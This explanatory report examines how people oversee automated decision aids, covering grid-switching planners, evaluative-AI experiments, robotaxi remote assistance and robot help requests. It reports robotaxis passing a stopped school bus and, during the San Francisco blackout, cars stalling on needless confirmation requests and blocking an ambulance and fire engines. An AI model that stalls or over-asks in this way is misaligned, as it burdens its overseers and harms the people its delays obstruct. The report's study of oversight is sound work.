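Power divides between parallel routes in inverse proportion to their reactance, a measure of how strongly a line opposes alternating current. In an invented example, 100 megawatts (MW) flows over a short route with a reactance of 1 and a long route with a reactance of 3. The short route carries 75 MW, or 115% of its 65 MW limit. If opening a coupler adds enough line to double the short route's reactance, that route's flow drops to 60 MW, or 92% of its limit, and the long route carries the other 40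 MW.

Switching wears out equipment, carries a small risk of failure or error, and leaves the grid in a less familiar state. Operators therefore prefer to keep all couplers closed when they can.

### How GridOptions builds its plans

*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a first version that covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks. Even a small area allows a huge number of plans. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) studies one day on part of TenneT's grid, with about 20,000 to 39,000 possible switching states in each hour. If one state is chosen for each of the 24 hours, the number of possible plans has more than 100 digits.

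GridOptions narrows them down in five steps:

1. It calculates the N-0 and N-1 loads for every allowed switching state in every hour, using a fast approximation. It leaves out states with more than three open couplers and states in which one failure would cut off part of the grid.
2. It keeps states that stay within the limits for many hours in a row, and makes sure that every hour has some to choose from.
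3. It treats each state in each hour as a point on a map and finds the cheapest path from the first hour to the last.
4. It groups the resulting plans by the substations they affect and picks a few from each group.
5. It recalculates the selected plans with the detailed simulation software that operators already use.

The cost of a path in step 3 is a weighted sum of several objectives, such as

cost = a × line load + b × number of changes + c × number of open couplers

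The software tries many random sets of weights for the objectives and keeps several of the best-scoring paths for each set, so nobody has to decide in advance which objective matters most. It also adds plans that hold one switching state all day.

Step 4 keeps near-copies from filling the list. On the day that Groeneveld and colleagues studied, 163.8 million plans were optimal, meaning that no other plan was at least as good on all four objectives and better on one. These plans offered only 83 distinct trade-offs, so a list of the 25 best-scoring plans could easily contain 25 versions of the same idea, differing only in details such as whether a switch happens at nine or ten o'clock. GridOptions instead takes from each group the best plan on each objective, the best on average, and some that need the fewest changes. There are usually four or five groups, which gives 20 to 30 plans.

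### The comparison table

For each plan, the screen shows four figures for every hour of the day: the highest N-1 load, the highest N-0 load, the number of substations to switch, and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loads above the warning thresholds. Operators can compare each alternative with their usual plan, which keeps every coupler closed. In Viebahn and colleagues' example, the usual plan has many overloaded hours, and an alternative removes all but one.

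An operator who likes a plan can open the detailed results for any hour and see which switches would move, drawn in the same style as in the main control system. Operators can also sort and filter the table, which is useful because 25 plans with four figures for each of 24 hours come to 2,400 numbers.

The tool doesn't switch anything itself. If nobody picks a plan, the grid stays in its usual state, and the operators on shift the next day have to deal with any overload that appears. They will know more about the actual flows but have less time and fewer remedies.

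### Choosing among three plans

The plans in this example are invented. All three keep the N-1 load below 100%.

| Plan | Highest N-1 load | Changes during the day | Most couplers open at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 91% | 4 | 2 |
| C | 80% | 5 | 3 |

Plan A is the simplest, and Plan C leaves the most spare capacity. Plan B is not the best on any objective, but neither of the others beats it on all three. Plan A is good enough if the forecast is exactly right, but if every flow is 5% higher, it reaches 103%, while B reaches 96% and C 84%. An operator who distrusts the solar forecast therefore has good reason to accept more switching.

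The operator may also have information that the software lacks. Suppose a maintenance crew will be working at substations where Plans A and C require switching. Koster explains that switching is loud and can endanger people nearby, so operators have to coordinate with staff on site. Plan B, which uses other substations, may then be the only practical choice.

A tool that showed just the plan with the lowest weighted cost would never offer Plan B. With a weight of 1 on load, b on changes and c on open couplers, the three costs are

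A = 98 + b + c  
B = 91 + 4b + 2c  
C = 80 + 5b + 3c

Plan B beats A only if 3b + c is less than 7, and beats C only if b + c is more than 11. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so trying more weights would not help. This is a general weakness of weighted sums. GridOptions reduces the problem by keeping runners-up as well as winners, so it would keep Plan B here. Among millions of plans, though, the runners-up may mostly be slight variations on the winner.

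Operators can't easily tell when a good plan is missing from the table. Groeneveld and colleagues compared an evolutionary search algorithm with an exact method. The best version of the evolutionary search found nine of the 83 trade-offs and no plan that kept the highest load below 100%. The exact method found such plans, including some with only one change during the day, in under three minutes once the load calculations were done. The study shows that a varied and reasonable-looking set can leave out the plans an operator would most want. It didn't compare either method with GridOptions, so how many good plans GridOptions misses remains unknown from this study.

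### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, offers a wider theory behind showing options without a favourite. He describes two imaginary friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most AI tools that explain their recommendations work like Bluster, and Miller argues that they should work more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

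Miller mainly argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer. An explanation doesn't fix this, because it mostly supports the answer already given, and many people don't read it closely. The pilots who judged a poor first suggestion less strictly than its alternative had much the same problem. Miller says experts tend to narrow a problem to a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence about each one, so a tool should help them find that evidence.

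Miller proposes this only for important, infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable and has time to explore. That clearly excludes collision avoidance. Planning the next day's grid fits most of the description, although operators do it every evening.

When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. The vote is weak evidence, since people may like the idea of careful advice more than the work of using it. Miller cites experiments in which designs that made people think harder slightly reduced overreliance, but participants liked those designs least.

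GridOptions is only partly an application of evaluative AI, though *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one. Its table shows the strengths and weaknesses of each plan, but operators can't enter a plan of their own and see how it compares, which is the main thing Prudence lets them do. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list this as a possible improvement and say the tool still needs to measure uncertainty, which would help an operator judge whether Plan A's two-point margin is enough.

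### Experiments on evaluative AI

The experiments have produced conflicting results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), Le and colleagues asked people to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices without the answer. Showing evidence for every option made decisions more accurate and reduced overreliance without slowing people down, but people went against the AI slightly more often when it was right.

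*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Each of the 375 participants was given 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. The error score in the table is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

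| Help from the AI | Error score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last row, which is closest to Miller's proposal, has the worst score. The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.154), but the differences in time between the groups with and without evidence were statistically significant. All five groups rated their mental workload similarly. Only 63% of the people who could request evidence looked at both sides every time.

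Any kind of help would have had difficulty improving people's estimates in this test, because the AI's own score was 0.178, not much better than that of people working alone. Participants also made only four estimates each and had no special knowledge of incomes, whereas Miller's argument is largely about experts. The result still matters for designers because it shows that people may not use the evidence even when it is one click away.

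More recent work hasn't settled the question. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, accepts that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation, but argues that the effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are high and there is time. In the 2026 study, clinicians did best with only the AI's prediction, but this is stronger evidence against extra explanation than against sets of options.

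Short lists have some direct support. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people classified images more accurately when the AI narrowed the possibilities to the few most likely. But a short list of labels for one image is much easier to take in than 25 day-long plans, and none of these experiments tested a set that large.

### Too many unfamiliar plans

TenneT encountered this problem before any experiment had measured it. Viebahn and colleagues worried that a new set of plans every day would overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The calculations also took too long, so the first deployment used a fixed shortlist. The software tested the same plans against each day's forecast, and the team updated the list about once a month after analysing past days and discussing new plans with operators.

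A fixed list is a sensible compromise, but it gives up some of the benefit of the search because the best plan can change quickly. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), which tested another optimiser on data from two European grid operators, found vastly different results for different hours on the same grid. A fixed list will sometimes leave out the best plan for the day, but operators will already understand the plans it includes. That is probably a good trade if the alternative is a better plan that nobody has time to check.

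In Kornowicz's experiment, each estimate took 10 to 16 seconds longer with evidence than with a recommendation alone. Even a delay of several minutes would hardly matter to someone planning the next day, though it would matter much more during a live overload. Koster found that operators under pressure sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loads, and that extra information about longer-term problems hindered them.

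### What operators do with the plans

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often cut the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%. They also say these plans are significantly better than the ones operators often consider, but give no figures to compare them. The gains are calculated changes in power flows, assuming that the forecast is right and that an operator chooses the plan and carries it out. They don't show how often operators do so, or whether they choose well.

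According to NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States have partly developed or working tools of this kind, with savings of up to $100 million. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and advises the control-room operators. The savings are a good reason to develop the tools, but they are little help in deciding which screen an operator needs, because a colleague has often already narrowed down the options.

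Koster gives the best account of operators at work. He observed eight TenneT operators during the second half of one shift and the first half of the next, and spoke with four of them. The operators consulted GridOptions to compare its plans with their own judgement. The tool was at an early stage, and Koster did not measure how often they used it or followed its plans.

One overload during those hours shows the limits of planning ahead. An operator saw the load on a line rise to 110%, although the forecast had shown no problem there, and began to look for a backup plan. At 120%, alarms went off, confirming that he had to act. He simulated two ways of rerouting the power, but neither was enough, and redispatch would have taken too long. He isolated part of the grid, which removed the overload but left that part without protection against a further failure. He then arranged for two producers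 to cut their output. The cause turned out to be a facility that had declared zero output but was producing 70 MW.

No set of day-ahead plans would have included a response to that overload, because the forecast behind the plans was wrong. The operator had to come up with the options himself, and the software only tested them. A tool that could quickly evaluate his ideas and suggest others might have helped, which is another reason to let operators enter their own plans.

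### The ACAT study

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot test in which researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States measured one person using ACAT, an early prototype of a grid assistant. When the loss of a component would push the grid past its limits, ACAT recommends a single sequence of actions, not a set of alternatives.

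The participant worked through seven simulated emergencies, once with ACAT and once without it, on different days. He took longer with ACAT in four of the seven. In three of those four, he had ACAT the first time he saw the problem, so practice may explain why he was faster without it. The fourth is stronger evidence that ACAT slowed him down, because he had already solved that problem without ACAT and still took almost twice as long with its advice.

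He also trusted ACAT less than his written procedures. In five of the seven scenarios, he rated it lower on every part of the trust questionnaire, with averages of about 2 out of 5 for ACAT and 3 for the procedures. One reason was that ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know them by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. Another was that it proposed cutting off customers' power too often. Operators treat this as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without it.

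In some scenarios he made fewer or smaller changes to the grid when ACAT was available, and Wenskovitch and colleagues take this as a sign that it helped. But he often ignored its advice, and in at least one of these cases he had already seen the problem. The study can't show whether ACAT improves decisions. It was mainly a trial of the research method, and it was useful for finding faults the developers had missed, such as the numbering problem, which an operator could have pointed out early on.

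### AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET, a larger European project running from October 2023 to March 2027, is developing AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Bessa presented the project's platform in *AINETUS* in February 2026. It combines alerts and recommendations on one screen. Operators see a live view of the network, a timeline of events, notifications about risks, and suggested actions they can adopt.

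The platform also includes software that tries to predict when the AI agent will fail. An operator could then get one alert that a line may overload and another that the agent's advice about that line may be unreliable. Like the confidence labels for uncrewed vehicles, the second alert will help most if operators have a better alternative when it appears.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of the project's progress to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios for the planned evaluation, with protocols for assessing workload, trust and user experience. It reports several advances in the algorithms but no results from operators. The developers planned to combine the components at the French grid operator RTE in April 2026.

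### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these systems to support human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

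- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

GridOptions leaves the decision to the operator, so it would easily meet the fourth requirement. The first three are harder to demonstrate. An operator who doesn't know how uncertain the forecast is, or that the search may have missed a better plan, can't fully understand the tool's limits. Observing what operators do on days when the plans are poor would give much better evidence of effective oversight than the fact that they can reject a plan.

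The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A tool for comparing plans the day before may not be a safety component, and software that relies mainly on conventional optimisation may not count as AI under the Act. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that the first step for GridOptions is a full assessment of its risks and legal requirements. The rules for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

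## Driverless cars that ask remote staff for help

In what companies call remote assistance, a driverless car requests help and a person gives it information or advice, but the car still does the driving. A driverless taxi that stops beside a school bus needs an answer within seconds, whereas a grid operator has part of an evening to compare plans for the next day. The remote operator works in an office, perhaps on another continent, and moves straight on to a request from a different car.

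In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance, and their replies give the most detailed public account of it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in six US cities, rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because its operators deal with a car only when it asks for help and don't follow it through its journey.

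### How Waymo's cars get an answer

Waymo calls its remote operators agents. In Waymo's reply to Markey, the company's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, describes a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification.
3. The agent answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then uses it or rejects it.
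5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for the next request.

The exchange takes seconds on average, and the car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime. McNamara says cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. He also gives an example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines.

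These numbers don't show how often the cars need help. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each request took an agent 20 seconds, 70 agents could handle 12,600 requests an hour, or one for every 1.9 miles of driving. The real rate is probably much lower, since agents who were busy every second couldn't handle a surge in requests, but the staffing figures alone don't rule out fairly frequent help.

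Requests range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to finding a way around an obstacle. Agents must pass a test for each type of request, and the software gives them only the tools they have qualified to use. The most experienced agents form the Event Response Team, which works only in the US and deals with collisions, police, riders and towing. Its members can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo said in February that they had never done so outside training.

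Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time, and an agent who makes a mistake loses certification until they have retrained. The two measures can conflict, since an agent who looks at a scene for another ten seconds may be more accurate but will be slower.

### Approving a plan and driving the car

May Mobility's remote agents can suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the car has proposed and that may fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. The car still validates the choice and may reject, adjust or delay it. Motional's cars also send a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area.

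When agents approve a plan instead of answering a factual question, they know what the car will do after a "yes". But they also see the machine's solution first, and seeing a machine's solution first made some airline pilots judge a poor route too leniently. None of the companies has published a comparison of the two methods.

Tesla goes further and sometimes lets remote operators drive the car. They normally give advice, change the car's path or move it a short distance. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 2 mph, or up to 10 mph if the car's software allows it. At 10 mph, a half-second delay between the camera and the brakes lets the car travel 2.2 metres before it starts to respond. The same delay hardly matters when an agent answers a query from a stopped car.

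The companies also differ in what their vehicles do if nobody answers. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without a reply, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection. Waymo's cars look for a safe place to pull over if the connection fails, but San Francisco had a different problem, in which the connection worked but no agent was free.

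### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, which legally requires approaching drivers to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus.

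An empty Waymo coming toward a school bus was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and a car behind it then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and there was no crash.

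The NTSB's account is preliminary. The agency has not explained why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see or which other answers the screen offered, so the explanations below are inferences.

The question combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that the vehicle is something else, that it is a school bus with its signals off, or perhaps that the agent could not see any signals. "Active signals" is also vague, since a bus has turn signals and hazard lights as well as red stop lights. A clearer version would be "Are the red lights flashing or the stop arms out?", with "Yes", "No" and "Can't tell" as answers. If the agent chooses "Can't tell", the car should stay where it is.

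The agent may also have had a poor view. Flashing lights can look dark in a still image, and a stop arm is hard to see from some angles. Four cars had passed the bus by the time the agent answered, which could have made traffic look free to go. A slow connection is a less likely explanation, because the bus was already stopped when the Waymo sent its question and its arms were still out when the Waymo moved. A picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

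The wording also omits what the car will do after each answer. The wrong "No" sent an empty car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept the car waiting a little longer. An agent who treats the question as routine labelling may not consider that difference. Adding "If you answer No, the car will pass" would make the stakes obvious.

The NTSB mentions only one agent and one answer before the car moved. The car could in principle have rejected the answer, but this safeguard is probably weakest for questions like this one. A car can detect a cyclist in a suggested path without human help, but it would have had little need to ask about the bus's signals if it could reliably detect that they were active.

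### How much a single "No" should count

A rough calculation shows why a second check could be worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car puts the chance of active signals at 90%, and that agents answer this kind of question correctly 99% of the time. After one "No", the odds of active signals fall from 9:1 to

(9 × 0.01):(1 × 0.99)

The probability that the bus is active is about 8%. If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for an inactive one, the threshold rule for alerts implies that the car should go only if this probability is below about 0.1%. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the probability to 0.09%, which is just low enough for the car to go.

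The second answer is worth this much only if the two agents make mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same unclear image would probably make the same mistake, so the second agent should get a later image or a different camera view. The extra work would be limited because a "Yes" keeps the car stopped and needs no confirmation.

### Recalls and investigations

A software fault, as well as the agent's answer, could lead a Waymo to pass a school bus. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, an article on CarComplaints.com, quotes Waymo's recall filing on the 2025 fault. The software could classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and the car could then drive on to get out of the way. Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

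The Austin incident happened after that update. On 9 November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

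Waymo also argues that its cars are better around school buses than human drivers. Its safety chief told CBS News in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, and pointed to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. The comparison is reasonable, since five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, but it requires a violation rate per encounter for both groups, and the figure for human drivers is only a total.

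The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so its conclusions on the probable cause are due in early 2027. They should help show how much the agent, the question and the software each contributed.

In November 2026 Waymo issued two further recalls, over closed freeway lanes and over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California had barred the cars from freeways after several entered active construction zones. Remote staff could plausibly help in these situations, but only if the car recognises that something is unusual and asks.

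### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote agent a confirmation request before they crossed. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small.

In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

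The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes the consequences in its account of a city hearing the following March. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency services, so the city had trouble getting help with the cars in its way.

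Waymo says its cars can drive safely without an agent, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the waiting cars hit anyone. But a stationary car can cause serious harm by blocking a fire engine. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car's level of autonomy should depend partly on what it does while it waits. If it pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs at a lower level than Waymo claims.

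### How a backlog grows

Suppose all 70 agents are available and each request takes 20 seconds. Together they can handle 3.5 requests a second. If cars send 4 a second, the backlog grows by 30 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes about 86 seconds to reach an agent. After half an hour, 900 are waiting and the delay is over four minutes.

Demand in this example exceeds capacity by only 14%. If the scenes become harder to judge and each request takes 25 seconds, capacity falls to 2.8 requests a second and the backlog grows much faster, by 72 requests a minute. Waiting cars also block other cars, which may then need help too. The backlog can't grow forever, because the number of cars is limited and a car that is already waiting is unlikely to send many new requests.

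The number of dark signals alone doesn't explain the San Francisco backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 20-second answer, the total would have been 39 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in about 33 minutes. The figure of 70 agents is from two months later, but if it applied, the requests must have arrived very unevenly, taken much longer than 20 seconds, or reached far fewer than 70 suitable agents. Smith speculates that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He also speculates that agents may have answered, but the cars accepted none of their suggestions.

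Hiring more agents is an expensive way to prepare for a rare surge. In the example, 80 agents would barely keep up with 4 requests a second, and a larger blackout would overwhelm them. It makes more sense to keep the cars from asking the same question thousands of times. Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. One person's judgement about the whole area can then replace a separate confirmation at every junction, although a mistaken judgement would affect every car.

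The order in which staff handle requests also matters. With 300 cars waiting, first come, first served would leave a car that is blocking an ambulance stuck for 86 seconds before anyone looks at it, while a priority system could put it first. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a form of triage, but it would not disclose its ratio of agents to vehicles or say when it would have more capacity. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service when demand is too high. This limits the number of requests, but only if the company acts before the cars are stuck.

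### When a machine should ask

A request is worthwhile if human help is expected to do more good than the interruption does harm. Many machines use a simpler test and ask whenever they seem to be in trouble. They can therefore ask about problems that a person can't do much about, or that they would soon have resolved alone.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained software to predict how much progress a robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add. The training data came from 134 simulated missions in which a robot explored tunnels and people sometimes gave it a new waypoint, a place on the map to head for. The software learned to ask for help mainly when it predicted little progress alone and a large gain from help.

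Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while also checking the labels on objects it had detected. Each person did one ten-minute session without alerts, one with fixed rules and one with the learned software. The fixed rules raised an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
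|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned software sent fewer requests, and people explored more with less effort. The differences in trust were not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may have found the fixed rules easier to understand, because a robot that stops moving looks as if it needs help.

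This is good evidence that asking less often can improve the result, but a robotaxi company could not use the method without changes. The software learned to increase the area explored, and a bad decision usually delayed the robot only a little. A car's software would also have to account for rare but very serious mistakes, which are unlikely to appear in 134 missions. There was also only one robot per person. In a blackout, the delay caused by a request depends on how many other cars are waiting, so each car would need data on the length of the queue.

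The value of help also depends on who gives it. In an earlier study, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2025), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could give it one waypoint in each. Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people, often before the robot reached the point where it would fail. With their help, the robot covered about as much ground as it did alone. Intermediate and experienced people improved its performance, but in one tunnel the robot did better alone than with human help.

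Novices were also the most confident, averaging 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for the intermediate group. Only 19 people gave these ratings, and the whole study had just five experienced participants. The main analysis also seems to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Even so, the results support Waymo's policy of testing agents on each type of request, because an agent's confidence may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

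Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help rather than leave them to notice a problem, and novices had the strongest preference. A robotaxi fleet has little alternative, since one agent can't watch 43 cars. But if a car fails to ask for help when it should, nobody may notice.

### Touch alerts and remote workstations

An agent who is looking at a screen may miss another message on it, so researchers have tried alerts that people can feel. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated car or drone as up to three other vehicles closed in on it. A vest with 40 small motors vibrated at a point that matched the direction of each approaching vehicle. Participants used the screens alone, the vest alone or both together.

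| Average self-rating | Screens | Vest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Situation awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

People rated their awareness higher with the vest, and their workload hardly changed. Surprisingly, this was true even when the screens were off. The vest may have helped because it pointed to each hazard, whereas people using the screens had to search four camera views. But these are self-ratings, as in the spacecraft assistant's laboratory test, and the vest always pointed the right way. People could feel just as well informed by a detector that sometimes pointed the wrong way.

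Every trial began its hazard phase with the same one-second sound, and the experiment didn't vary when the alert arrived, so it can't show whether an earlier warning would help. Touch seems most useful for an operator who continuously supervises a few vehicles. It would have done little for the Austin agent, who had evidently noticed the request.

German law requires a "technical supervisor" for highly automated vehicles. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes a test of a whole prototype workstation from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The 34 participants, who had the professional background for the supervisor role, resolved typical requests in a simulator while doing a second task. They understood the situations well enough to resolve them quickly, and they rated the workstation favourably.

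These participants match real staff much better than students would, and the second task made the test harder. Adding ambiguous questions and misleading camera views would be a useful next step, because quick answers in typical situations don't show how often people would make the kind of mistake that occurred in Austin.

Remote operators risk boredom as well as overload. In DLR's *On the road to autonomous driving* (2022), the researcher Michael Oehl compares them to train drivers and flight controllers, who can't work at full capacity all the time but also need enough to do. Staffing for a surge makes it harder to keep operators occupied, because the spare ones will be idle on most days. Schrank's *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface* (2026) proposes a workstation that adapts to the situation or the operator's state, which might help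 with both boredom and overload.

The way an agent enters a path also affects how many cars they can help. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods for guiding cars past road works, with up to four cars needing help at once: planning a path, setting waypoints and guiding the car's trajectory. The 23 participants resolved the fewest requests with trajectory guidance. When requests are queued, a tool that adds a few seconds to each one reduces the number that can be handled, just as having fewer staff would.

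### The companies' safety case

The companies mainly argue that the car still controls its own driving, so a remote agent can't steer it into a pedestrian, and it should reject advice that conflicts with its sensor data. Waymo adds that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas.

That record is strong evidence about the safety of the whole system, including the remote agents, but much weaker evidence about whether the agents' answers are right. Crash statistics don't include a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or one that blocks an ambulance.

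Waymo also logs every exchange and had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025. The auditors visited a site for several days, reviewed the training and confirmed that the work met an industry definition of remote assistance. Waymo has not published an error rate for the staff's answers, which would be a more direct measure of their quality.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* criticises the industry on five points. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Waymo is the only company that uses staff overseas, and the only one where a large share of the staff lack a US driving licence. Delays vary widely between companies. The Austin incident casts doubt on the assurance that cars will ignore dangerous advice.

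The criticism about delays is the least convincing. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. Waymo's agents in the Philippines have a median delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 in the US. That extra tenth of a second is tiny compared with the time an agent needs to look at the scene, and the wait for a free agent can be far longer than either.

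Licences matter more for some requests than for others. An agent can check whether a car is empty without knowing US traffic law, but might need that knowledge to decide whether a car may pass a school bus. Waymo says it trains overseas staff in local road rules. The agent in the Austin incident was in Michigan, so moving all the work to the US would not have prevented that mistake.

Markey's office has a stronger case about the missing figures. Waymo objects that a raw count of requests would mislead people because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection, but Waymo could instead publish how often an answer changes what a car does. Motional has released one figure of this sort, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Because that is a share rather than a rate, the total number of interactions could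 still have risen.

For questions like the one in Austin, the most useful figures would be how often agents are wrong and how often the car catches the mistake. If agents wrongly answered "No" once in 1,000 times and cars rejected half of those answers, cars would still drive past one in every 2,000 active buses that prompted a question. Regulators could compare that rate with the one for human drivers and see whether a clearer question or a second agent reduced the cars' rate.

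## Software agents that ask for approval

AI agents that write code or operate a computer can delete files, send messages and spend money, so many stop before a risky step and request permission. A driverless car requests help when its software can't determine something, such as whether a school bus has its signals on, whereas a coding agent often requests permission just because a rule requires consent for that kind of command, even if nothing about the command is in doubt. The operator is usually the person who set the task, and may have set several others at the same time.

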